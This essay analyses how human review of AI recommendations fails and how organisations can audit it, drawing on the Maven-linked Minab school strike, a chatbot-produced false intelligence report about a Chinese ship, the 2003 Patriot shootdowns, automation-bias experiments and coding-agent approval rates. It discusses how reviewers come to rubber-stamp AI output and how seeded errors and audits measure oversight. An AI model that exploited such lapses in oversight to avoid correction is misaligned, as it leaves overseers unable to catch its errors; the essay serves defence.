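The schedule then left little time to find the mistake. The administration wanted an overwhelming first strike, which the officials said shortened the time for finalising targets. Staff had once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and check that they suited the operation's aims. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes. The school, still listed as a Revolutionary Guard site, was entered into Maven with other potential targets, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

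The people who review a target before a strike normally include intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express, summarising the Bloomberg report, says that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high throughout these reviews. The reviewers seem to have accepted the same wrong premise rather than tested it independently. The Decoder says it is unclear whether anyone used an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target.

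Civilian-harm specialists map the civilians and civilian buildings around a target and suggest less risky ways to strike it. Their review had become routine but was not compulsory, and the officials said that none of US Central Command's specialists reviewed the site. They also said that the command had cut this team from ten people to one. A published review by the Defense Department's inspector general supports part of this account. Military Times reports that the review found that civilian-harm staff across the department had been lost or reassigned and that funding had ended for a data system they used. Nobody knows whether the specialists would have spotted the school.

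The officials also said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes the software, says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If the officials are right, these staff were counting on a check that Palantir did not think the software provided.

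*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others who blame the people who gathered the intelligence and compiled the target list. They say analysts missed public information about the school and changes in the images, and that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. An internet search could have found the school. The Decoder reports that Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led the Pentagon's Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

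This view is persuasive about where the error started, and the public evidence does not show that AI independently picked the school. But it doesn't explain why the error wasn't corrected. Albergotti's article appeared in March, six months before the officials described people relying on Maven to catch such errors. People may have created the bad record, and the software's speed and misplaced trust in it may have made others less likely to challenge the record. Whoever caused the error, accepting the recommendation was a missed override. The analyst had relevant information but no way to get it to someone who could stop the strike.

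After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. They could help a great deal with errors of this kind, but they may also encourage reviewers to leave the checking to Maven. Staff need to know exactly which databases and dates the software checks.

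### The Chinese ship

Another AI-related mistake during the same war nearly caused an international crisis, but people caught it in time. CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that US forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the story rested on four anonymous sources.

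According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, an analyst at a special operations command in Hawaii used a chatbot to examine intelligence about a ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts linked to a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which commanders treated like any other. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely. They discovered that AI had helped produce it and had misidentified the cargo.

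The check appears to have worked because the officials looked into where the report's conclusion came from. Rereading the report would probably not have been enough, because AI had put the error into a trusted format. At Minab, by contrast, the reviewers had little reason to check what the classification was based on.

Other differences may have helped. The officials had one ship to consider, rather than a list of more than 1,000 targets. Boarding a Chinese ship was obviously a serious step, while one more building on a long list of military sites may have seemed routine. Stopping also had little downside, since US forces could still follow the ship as it continued its voyage. And someone had the authority and time to halt an operation already under way.

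These explanations are inferences, because no published account explains the closer look. It may have been standard procedure, one person's suspicion or luck. All the earlier safeguards had failed, including the analyst's own judgment. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the military had no standard joint guidelines for catching them. A simple improvement would be to label any chatbot conclusion and attach the documents the chatbot used. With those, commanders could have made the same check before the aircraft took off.

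### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Unlike those cases, the Patriot, a US missile system that defends against aircraft and missiles, often requires a decision within seconds. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An error in the automated system set them off, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings contributed to them.

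A British inquiry reported in 2004 that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew could have stopped the engagement, but they had about a minute to decide whether to fire and little reason to suspect an error. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The inquiry added that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

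According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), crews in the F/A-18 case kept their launchers on standby after the earlier accident. When the system reported an incoming ballistic missile, an officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The officer meant only to prepare them, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired. Standby had worked as an override that could only prevent firing, and lifting it amounted to an order to fire. An override rule should therefore specify what happens when a hold ends. For most actions, requiring a new approval is safer.

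### What experiments show about effort

The cases suggest that people stop checking when they are busy or trust the system, but these causes are hard to separate after an accident. Experiments can vary them one at a time.

In three experiments at the Wharton School, Shaw and Nave studied what they call *cognitive surrender*, adopting an AI's answer without critical thought. They gave participants seven puzzles that each had an intuitive but wrong answer. Most participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give right answers to some puzzles and confident wrong answers to others.

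In the first experiment, people working without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to a chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were also about 12 points more confident on a 100-point scale than people without it, although about half of its answers were wrong. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that they have checked the AI's answer.

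The next two experiments tested a 30-second time limit, and small payments for right answers combined with immediate feedback. The table shows how often people rejected the chatbot's answer after consulting it.

| Condition | Right answers rejected (*f*) | Wrong answers rejected (*h*) | *h*/*f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 7.3% | 20.2% | 2.8 |
| No time limit | 19.7% | 25.4% | 1.3 |
| 30-second limit | 32.6% | 27.7% | 0.8 |
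| No payment or feedback | 12.4% | 20.0% | 1.6 |
| Payment and feedback | 7.8% | 42.3% | 5.4 |

The time limit did not make people follow wrong advice more often. They seemed to become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the change was not statistically significant, and some people who appeared to reject the advice may have run out of time. The limit clearly impaired people's own reasoning. On a puzzle without AI, 32.6% of those under time pressure got the right answer, compared with 46.9% of the others. Time pressure may therefore make overrides less effective even if people are just as willing to use them, because they are less likely to know the right answer.

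Payment and feedback doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected and reduced false overrides, so they improved people's judgment instead of just making them more suspicious. But people still accepted 58% of the wrong answers. The ratio of 5.4 was well above the break-even ratio of about one here, but it would be too low for software that is right 90% of the time. A staff in the middle of an operation also can't get immediate feedback on each decision.

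These were short puzzles with no lives at stake, and participants could not consult a second source. The results show how readily people stop thinking when a fluent answer is available, but not how often an intelligence officer would do so. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) suggests designing software to make people pause and verify an answer before accepting it. In the capacity example, a 30-second pause in each of 3,000 reviews would use about a tenth of the staff's time, so the software should get reviewers to use the pause to check the answer.

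Horowitz and Kahn's experiment is closer to military work. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the aircraft-identification task that Kahn and colleagues later gave to West Point cadets. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among people who knew the most.

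This matters when a headquarters suddenly needs more reviewers, because recruits with only a brief introduction to the software may be the most likely to accept whatever it recommends. However, the researchers did not assign knowledge of AI at random, so people who knew more about it may have differed in other ways. They also did not set out to test time pressure, whose effect they regarded as well established, though Shaw and Nave's results suggest that the effect is more complicated.

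People may also check recommendations less because the AI is good. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications and randomly varied the quality of the AI advice they received. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort, were more likely to pick the candidate it recommended, and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse AI. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, so a headquarters cannot rely on experience to keep its reviewers careful.

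### When people approve almost everything

Coding agents are a civilian example of high volume. An agent may ask its user dozens of times in an afternoon for permission to run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests.

The 93% approval rate could come from careful or careless review, and the approval log alone can't show which. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 93% of them. But a person who approves request after request may start clicking before reading.

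Anthropic's analysis of how people use the agent suggests that many respond by moving from approving each action ("in the loop") to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed ("on the loop"). New users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. Monitoring can be a sensible use of attention when a programmer can undo a bad change, but it would not suit a military strike, where the first mistake may be irreversible.

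### Slower reviews, independent sources and a right to stop

One response to this evidence is to stop relying on people as a safeguard. The crews in the Patriot cases accepted false alarms, and the Vincennes crew rejected a correct identification. If people make both mistakes under stress, requiring their approval for every action may cause delay and give the organisation someone to blame without adding much safety. This argument is strong for defence against incoming fire, where every second counts and operators have no extra information. There, an organisation may get more safety from testing the system and restricting where it can fire than from having a person approve each launch.

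The argument is much weaker for planned strikes, because an organisation can choose to give people more time. Albergotti's sources say the Minab compound was probably on a list of targets that the United States had compiled over decades. Staff could have checked such a site long before the war. If the 20 reviewers in the capacity example spread their work over 30 days, each review would get 144 minutes instead of 4.8. A short final check could then focus on recent changes, and the strikes could still happen quickly and all at once.

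Speed does have benefits. The Washington Institute quotes a US general who says AI has cut the time it takes to send threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Delaying those warnings for more review could get people killed. The planners of the first strikes also wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, so leaving a real missile base off the list could have been deadly. But Feldstein argues that leaders have confused the speed and number of strikes with military success. A commander therefore has to consider what the last few hundred targets add, as well as how quickly the staff can process them.

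If the list is longer than the staff can review, the commander can shorten it. If each recommendation gets three 15-minute reviews, the 20 people could handle 320 in their 12-hour shift. The commander would postpone the rest, starting with those that matter least or have the oldest intelligence. The commander could also choose to send every target through on time with a shallower review, but that choice is easier to make without noticing.

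More time alone would not have been enough at Minab, because the record stayed wrong for years when nobody was in a hurry. The reviewers needed a source that did not depend on the record, such as a recent image compared with an older one, a public map or the school's website. AI could do much of that searching, and a person would then have to resolve any conflict it found. This would divide the work better than having people approve one system's output all day.

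Teams still need a right to stop when a conflict is unresolved. Under the sample rule, a planned strike waits while an objection is unresolved, unless the commander decides to go ahead. A target that has not had its full review by the deadline should also wait, so that it is not approved just because the staff could not keep up.

### Signs that an override has stopped working

Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", Military Times reported. She called for tests under realistic time pressure, including tests of whether operators can interrupt the system. Between tests, a headquarters can check records it already keeps for signs of trouble.

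The 20 reviewers could average 4.8 minutes per review and still rush most of them, for example by spending one minute on each of 2,000 reviews and 12.4 minutes on each of the other 1,000. The staff should therefore look at the shortest reviews and the busiest hours separately.

| What to look at | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Length of each review | Many reviews are too short for anyone to have opened a source report. |
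| Overrides and holds in quiet and busy hours | People override less when the queue is long, although the software is no more accurate. |
| Sources that reviewers opened | All the reviewers of a target relied on the same record, or opened nothing but the recommendation. |
| Targets at the deadline | Some go ahead with a review missing. |
| Holds | The chief lifts them without any new information, or people stop using them. |
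| What reviewers think others are checking | Each stage believes that another stage, or the software, checks the age of the intelligence. |

Staff can compare override rates in quiet and busy hours without knowing which recommendations were wrong. Suppose the software is wrong 10% of the time, and staff override 10 of every 100 recommendations in quiet hours but only 3 in busy hours. Even if all three busy-hour overrides are correct, staff are still accepting seven wrong recommendations in every 100. This holds only if the software's error rate is about the same in both periods, so staff should first check whether the busy hours brought easier cases.

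The last sign in the table won't appear in any log, but a commander can find it by asking each reviewer separately who would notice if a target's record were ten years old. If the intelligence officer says the software would, and the software's operators say the intelligence officer would, nobody is checking how old the records are.

The staff should agree beforehand how to respond to a warning sign, since overloaded people have little time to debate it. For example, they could time how long it takes to open and read one independent source. If more than a tenth of reviews took less time than that, the cell would stop taking new recommendations for planned strikes until it had cleared the queue.

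## Training the team and auditing its overrides

Records of rushed reviews and unopened sources can show that people have stopped checking. It is harder to tell whether their overrides are any good, partly because the people who make them often never find out.

### Why experience can mislead

In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) model a doctor who decides whether to order a biopsy for each of a series of patients. Software makes a recommendation each time, but the doctor doesn't know whether it is more accurate than they are. A biopsy reveals whether the patient was ill, and so whether the software was right. Without a biopsy, the doctor doesn't find out, so their opinion of the software stays the same. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this *verification bias*.

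Suppose the doctor trusts the software and orders a biopsy only when it recommends one. The doctor then sees its false alarms, but not the healthy patients it correctly cleared. If the disease is rare, false alarms make up so much of what the doctor sees that even good software seems unreliable. The doctor starts to override it and orders biopsies it did not recommend. When these find no disease, the doctor begins to trust the software again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if few enough patients are ill, the doctor never stops wavering, even though the software is better than the doctor.

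When the disease is common, the danger is the opposite. The doctor sees many cases that the software caught and none that it missed, so they may become permanently convinced that the software is better than they are, even when it is worse.

Suppose good software correctly classifies 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones, while bad software correctly classifies 70% of each. By the formulas in the proofs, the doctor never settles on trusting the good software if fewer than about 33% of patients are ill. If more than about 65% are ill, the doctor may end up trusting the bad software. Between those figures, the doctor eventually learns whether the software is good or bad.

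This is a mathematical model, not a study of real doctors, but it offers another explanation for persistent false overrides. People who seem averse to algorithms may never see the evidence that would change their minds. Staff who cancel a strike may not learn whether the recommendation was right, just as doctors who don't order a biopsy may not learn whether it was needed. Sending a drone to look at some of the rejected targets would supply the missing evidence.

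Practice with the software is a poor substitute for learning the facts. Participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* got no explicit feedback, and on average they showed no sign of learning during the experiment. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), the only feedback was the algorithm's prediction. Participants who got this advice made first predictions at least as accurate as the algorithm's more often than people who got no advice, but their accuracy measured against the truth improved only weakly.

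### Blaming the wrong adviser

Feedback may come too late to show which recommendation caused a bad result. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 people each play six rounds of a naval battle game. Players had five aircraft to divide between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many to use for defense, and another how many to use for attack. Players made a decision every minute and received their final score after up to seven minutes.

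Players did best when they launched defenders late and a few at a time. The defence adviser tended to recommend launching several at once as soon as the enemy arrived, so its advice was the more important to override. The timing of attacks mattered less, but after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they kept the same defensive strategy, which was the part of the plan that needed correcting.

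The researchers inferred blame from these changes and did not analyse what players said about each adviser. The "best" strategy was the one that scored highest in these games. Players could see the running score, so they had some feedback. The result is suggestive, and a planning cell with a chain of AI tools would face a similar problem. If a strike fails because one tool misidentified the target, the staff may blame the tool that chose the missile.

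Parakh and Feigh suggest interfaces that show how much each decision contributed to the outcome. A headquarters could do this in an exercise by replaying a failed mission several times and changing one tool's recommendation each time. If the mission succeeds when the identification is corrected but still fails when the missile is changed, the staff knows it should have rejected the identification.

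### Whether skills fade

People also need to stay good at the task itself, or they will have little basis for rejecting the AI's answer. The best-known evidence that using AI can erode these skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks growths, switching it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared only examinations done without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months afterwards. This is a fall of six percentage points (95%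 confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so something other than the software may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Total examinations, including those with AI, nearly doubled. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the later patients may have differed in other ways. The fall was also largest at the centres that had started with the highest rates, and unusually high rates tend to drop back.

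A further doubt is that the later patients may have had fewer growths to find. With the software switched on, the detection rate was 25.3%, also below the earlier unaided rate. That difference could be chance, but if the software helped doctors find growths, having fewer to find could explain the low rate. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already slipped.

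Two other studies found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference that chance could easily explain. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any effect there may be a temporary habit.

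That explanation doesn't fit the Japanese results in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025). The hospital had the software in half its examination rooms for three years, and detection without it did not decline. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without the software. The letter suggests that the software may draw attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones. A headquarters should count serious errors separately, since software that marks every truck could distract an analyst from the one missile launcher.

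In a reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues call their work "hypothesis-generating". The evidence so far does not establish that a few months of using AI makes experts worse. But *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay* raises the possibility that people lose skill without noticing, so a headquarters should test its staff's skills rather than ask staff to judge their own.

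### Practice and seeded errors

One remedy is regular practice with the AI switched off. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend this, along with separate audits of performance with and without AI, in a letter that discusses the Polish study and shares its title. They argue that people can harmlessly lose a skill when a tool takes over part of their work, provided the organisation keeps the skills it needs when the tool is missing or wrong. A planning cell might therefore practise identifying vehicles and matching weapons by hand, in case jamming cuts off its software, and spend less time on formatting orders.

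Unaided practice may not be enough. The Polish doctors did almost half of their later examinations without AI, and detection fell in those examinations. Practice probably needs feedback too. Feedback combined with payment improved people's overrides in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments.

Training on the software's known errors can provide that feedback. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends teaching people which kinds of error to expect and how to weigh the AI's claims against outside evidence. General advice to be careful is too vague. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants worked on programming tasks with an AI agent whose output sometimes contained a hidden defect. They were often highly confident when they missed one. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it. A weapons officer who knows that the software tends to leave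 out cloud limits can check every infrared missile against the weather, and an instructor can tell the officer at once whether they found the fault.

A supervisor can run the same test during daily work with *seeded errors*, planting mistakes in the software's output and recording whether the reviewer catches them. This measures the catch rate, *h*, and may also keep reviewers alert. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people noticed more of an automated system's failures when the system was less reliable, although they still did worse than people doing the task by hand.

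The supervisor needs enough seeded errors to estimate the team's catch rate with useful precision. If the team catches 12 of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. If it catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. If other software also checks the plans, the supervisor should follow *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) and count the seeds that get past both the software and the people. Suppose the software catches 80 of 100 seeds and people catch 5 of the remaining 20. Only 15% get past both, but people catch just a quarter of the errors that reach them.

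As *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, seeded errors measure how well people detect the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. Like the cancer-heavy set of mammograms, they can also make people too suspicious, so the supervisor should keep seeds rare and track false overrides. A seed that everyone misses must never lead to a real strike, so the safest place for seeds is in practice plans that look real but that the system cannot send to any unit.

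### An audit in six steps

A headquarters can use its ordinary decisions to find out whether overrides are helping:

1. **Set the standard.** Before looking at any results, choose the period and define what counts as a right decision.
2. **Log every decision.** Record the person's first view before they see the recommendation, then the recommendation, the final decision, the reason and the outcome. Include the recommendations that people accepted, because the missed overrides are among them.
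3. **Mark the answers.** Give this job to someone who can't see which answer came from the AI. They should mark an answer "unknown" if the evidence is missing.
4. **Calculate *h* and *f*.** Divide the correct overrides by all the wrong recommendations, and the false overrides by all the right ones.
5. **Compare three scores.** The first views show how the person would have done alone, the recommendations show how the AI would have done alone, and the final decisions show how the team did.
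6. **Check for chance and cost.** Test whether luck could explain the difference, then allow for how much harm each kind of mistake does.

A person's first view is an imperfect measure of how well they judge alone, because people may try less hard when they know a recommendation is coming. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests also regularly measuring how many seeded faults reviewers catch without AI, which would help reveal reduced effort.

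### A worked example

Suppose an audit covers 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. The AI was right in 900 of them, and people overrode it in 120. Fifty overrides corrected a wrong recommendation and 70 replaced a right one, so overriding led to 20 fewer right decisions. The share of wrong recommendations that people overrode, *h*, is 50 out of 100, or 50%. The share of right recommendations that they overrode, *f*, is 70 out of 900, or about 8%. The ratio of *h* to *f* is about 6.4, below the break-even ratio of 9.

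| Who decides | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Person alone (first views) | 780 |
| AI alone | 900 |
| Team | 880 |

The team did much better than the person alone, so an audit that left out the AI's score working alone would have made the overrides look successful.

The override rate of 12% would have shown almost nothing about whether the overrides helped. With 100 wrong recommendations to find, the 120 overrides could have corrected all of them and produced a net gain of 80 right decisions. They could also all have replaced right recommendations with wrong decisions, for a loss of 120. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing the override rate with the AI's error rate, which can expose a reviewer who never overrides software that is known to make mistakes. But here the override rate of 12% was close to the error rate of 10%, and the overrides still did more harm than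 good.

The loss of 20 could be bad luck. The team and the AI made the same decision in 880 cases, so only the 120 overrides can show which did better. If overrides were equally likely to help or harm, the 120 results would be like coin tosses. A paired test (McNemar's test) divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum:

(70 − 50)/√120 = 1.83

This gives a *p* value of about 0.07, so a split at least this uneven would happen roughly 7% of the time by chance. The result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of about 4.1 percentage points to a gain of 0.1. Overrides may have done no harm, but they are unlikely to have helped much. If the true split is 50 to 70, the headquarters would need about 280 overrides, or some 2,300 decisions, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

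The calculation also assumes that each override is independent evidence. If 30 of the 70 harmful overrides came from one false report on one night, the evidence is weaker than the number of overrides suggests. The overrides as a whole would still be worth having if accepting a wrong recommendation did more than 1.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

Reason codes can show what to change. Suppose that of 40 overrides citing a new fact, 30 helped and 10 did harm, while of 80 citing only judgment, 20 helped and 60 did harm. The staff could keep making overrides of the first kind and turn the second kind into holds. They should then check whether the same difference appears in the next period's decisions, since anyone who splits the data in enough ways will eventually find a pattern that is only luck.

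### When nobody sees the outcome

The example assumes that the auditor knows the result of every override, but the decision often makes the result impossible to observe. A detained defendant cannot miss a hearing, so nobody learns whether detention was necessary. Suppose 35 of the 120 overrides clearly helped, 45 clearly harmed and 40 have no known result. The net effect could be anywhere from a gain of 30 to a loss of 50, and the auditor should report that range instead of excluding the 40 unknown cases.

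Random assignment can fill part of this gap. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that an experiment can measure whether recommendations improve a judge's decisions even though nobody knows how the detained people would have behaved. In the invented figures that follow, defendants are randomly assigned to two groups of 1,000, and the judge sees recommendations for only one group.

| | No recommendation | Recommendation shown |
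|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 720 |
| Released and committed a crime | 100 | 110 |
| Released and stayed out of trouble | 600 | 610 |

Because the groups were formed at random, both should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Call that number *N*. The judge unnecessarily detained *N* − 600 people without the recommendation and *N* − 610 with it. *N* cancels out when we subtract, so we don't need to know it. The recommendation therefore led to ten fewer unnecessary detentions and ten more crimes by released people, which left the total number of errors unchanged.

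This method works only if the recommendation affects defendants solely through the judge's decision, for example because nobody tells them about it. For the AI alone, the method gives only a range of possible answers, because the AI would release some people whom the judge detained, and we don't know how they would have behaved.

A headquarters could randomise low-risk choices, though it could not ethically carry out strikes at random. If a logistics officer and the software prefer different safe routes, a coin toss could sometimes decide which one a supply truck takes. Over many trips, the headquarters would learn whether the officer's overrides save time.

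Another way around the problem is to compare decision-makers, as in the mid-Atlantic bail study. Suppose a rota assigns similar reconnaissance requests to two officers almost at random, and one rejects 20% of the software's recommended flights while the other rejects 5%. The second officer's extra flights give some idea of what the first officer's rejected flights would have found. The method needs many similar cases, and it fails if all the difficult cases go to the same officer.

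For rare decisions, experts can review the file later. They should judge the decision using only what the staff knew at the time, without seeing the outcome or which choice was the AI's. Experts who know the outcome may condemn a sensible decision because it turned out badly. Even with these precautions, the review measures agreement with the experts, who may share the staff's blind spots.

### Exercises with known answers

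Exercises suit a command staff best, because the organisers can know the right answer to every case. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a way to build such cases for scientific work. The organisers work out the answer independently, keep one verified copy and introduce a single known error into another. For a strike under thick cloud, they could start with a plan that several specialists have checked, then replace its radar-guided missile with an infrared-guided one. Reviewers would get either the sound version or the faulty one.

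The same paper compares neutral instructions with an explicit request to audit the work. This comparison can help a headquarters choose a remedy. If 80% of officers find the wrong missile when told to look for a fault, but only 30% do in an ordinary review, they have the skill but aren't using it. The commander should look at their workload and their trust in the software. If only 30% find it either way, they need training or better sources.

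Suppose a staff reviews 100 plans and rejects 12 of the 20 faulty ones and 8 of the 80 sound ones. That gives an *h* of 60%, an *f* of 10% and a ratio of 6, so its overrides would raise accuracy if the software is right less than about 86% of the time. Because only 20 plans were faulty, the true threshold could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 89%. The staff could narrow that range by repeating the exercise with new plans.

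Officers may search harder in an exercise than on an ordinary night, so the organisers should compare its results with the catch rate for seeded errors in daily work. They should include some kinds of error that the training didn't cover, and repeat the exercise after each major software update, because an update can remove the mistakes that officers have learned to catch and introduce new ones.
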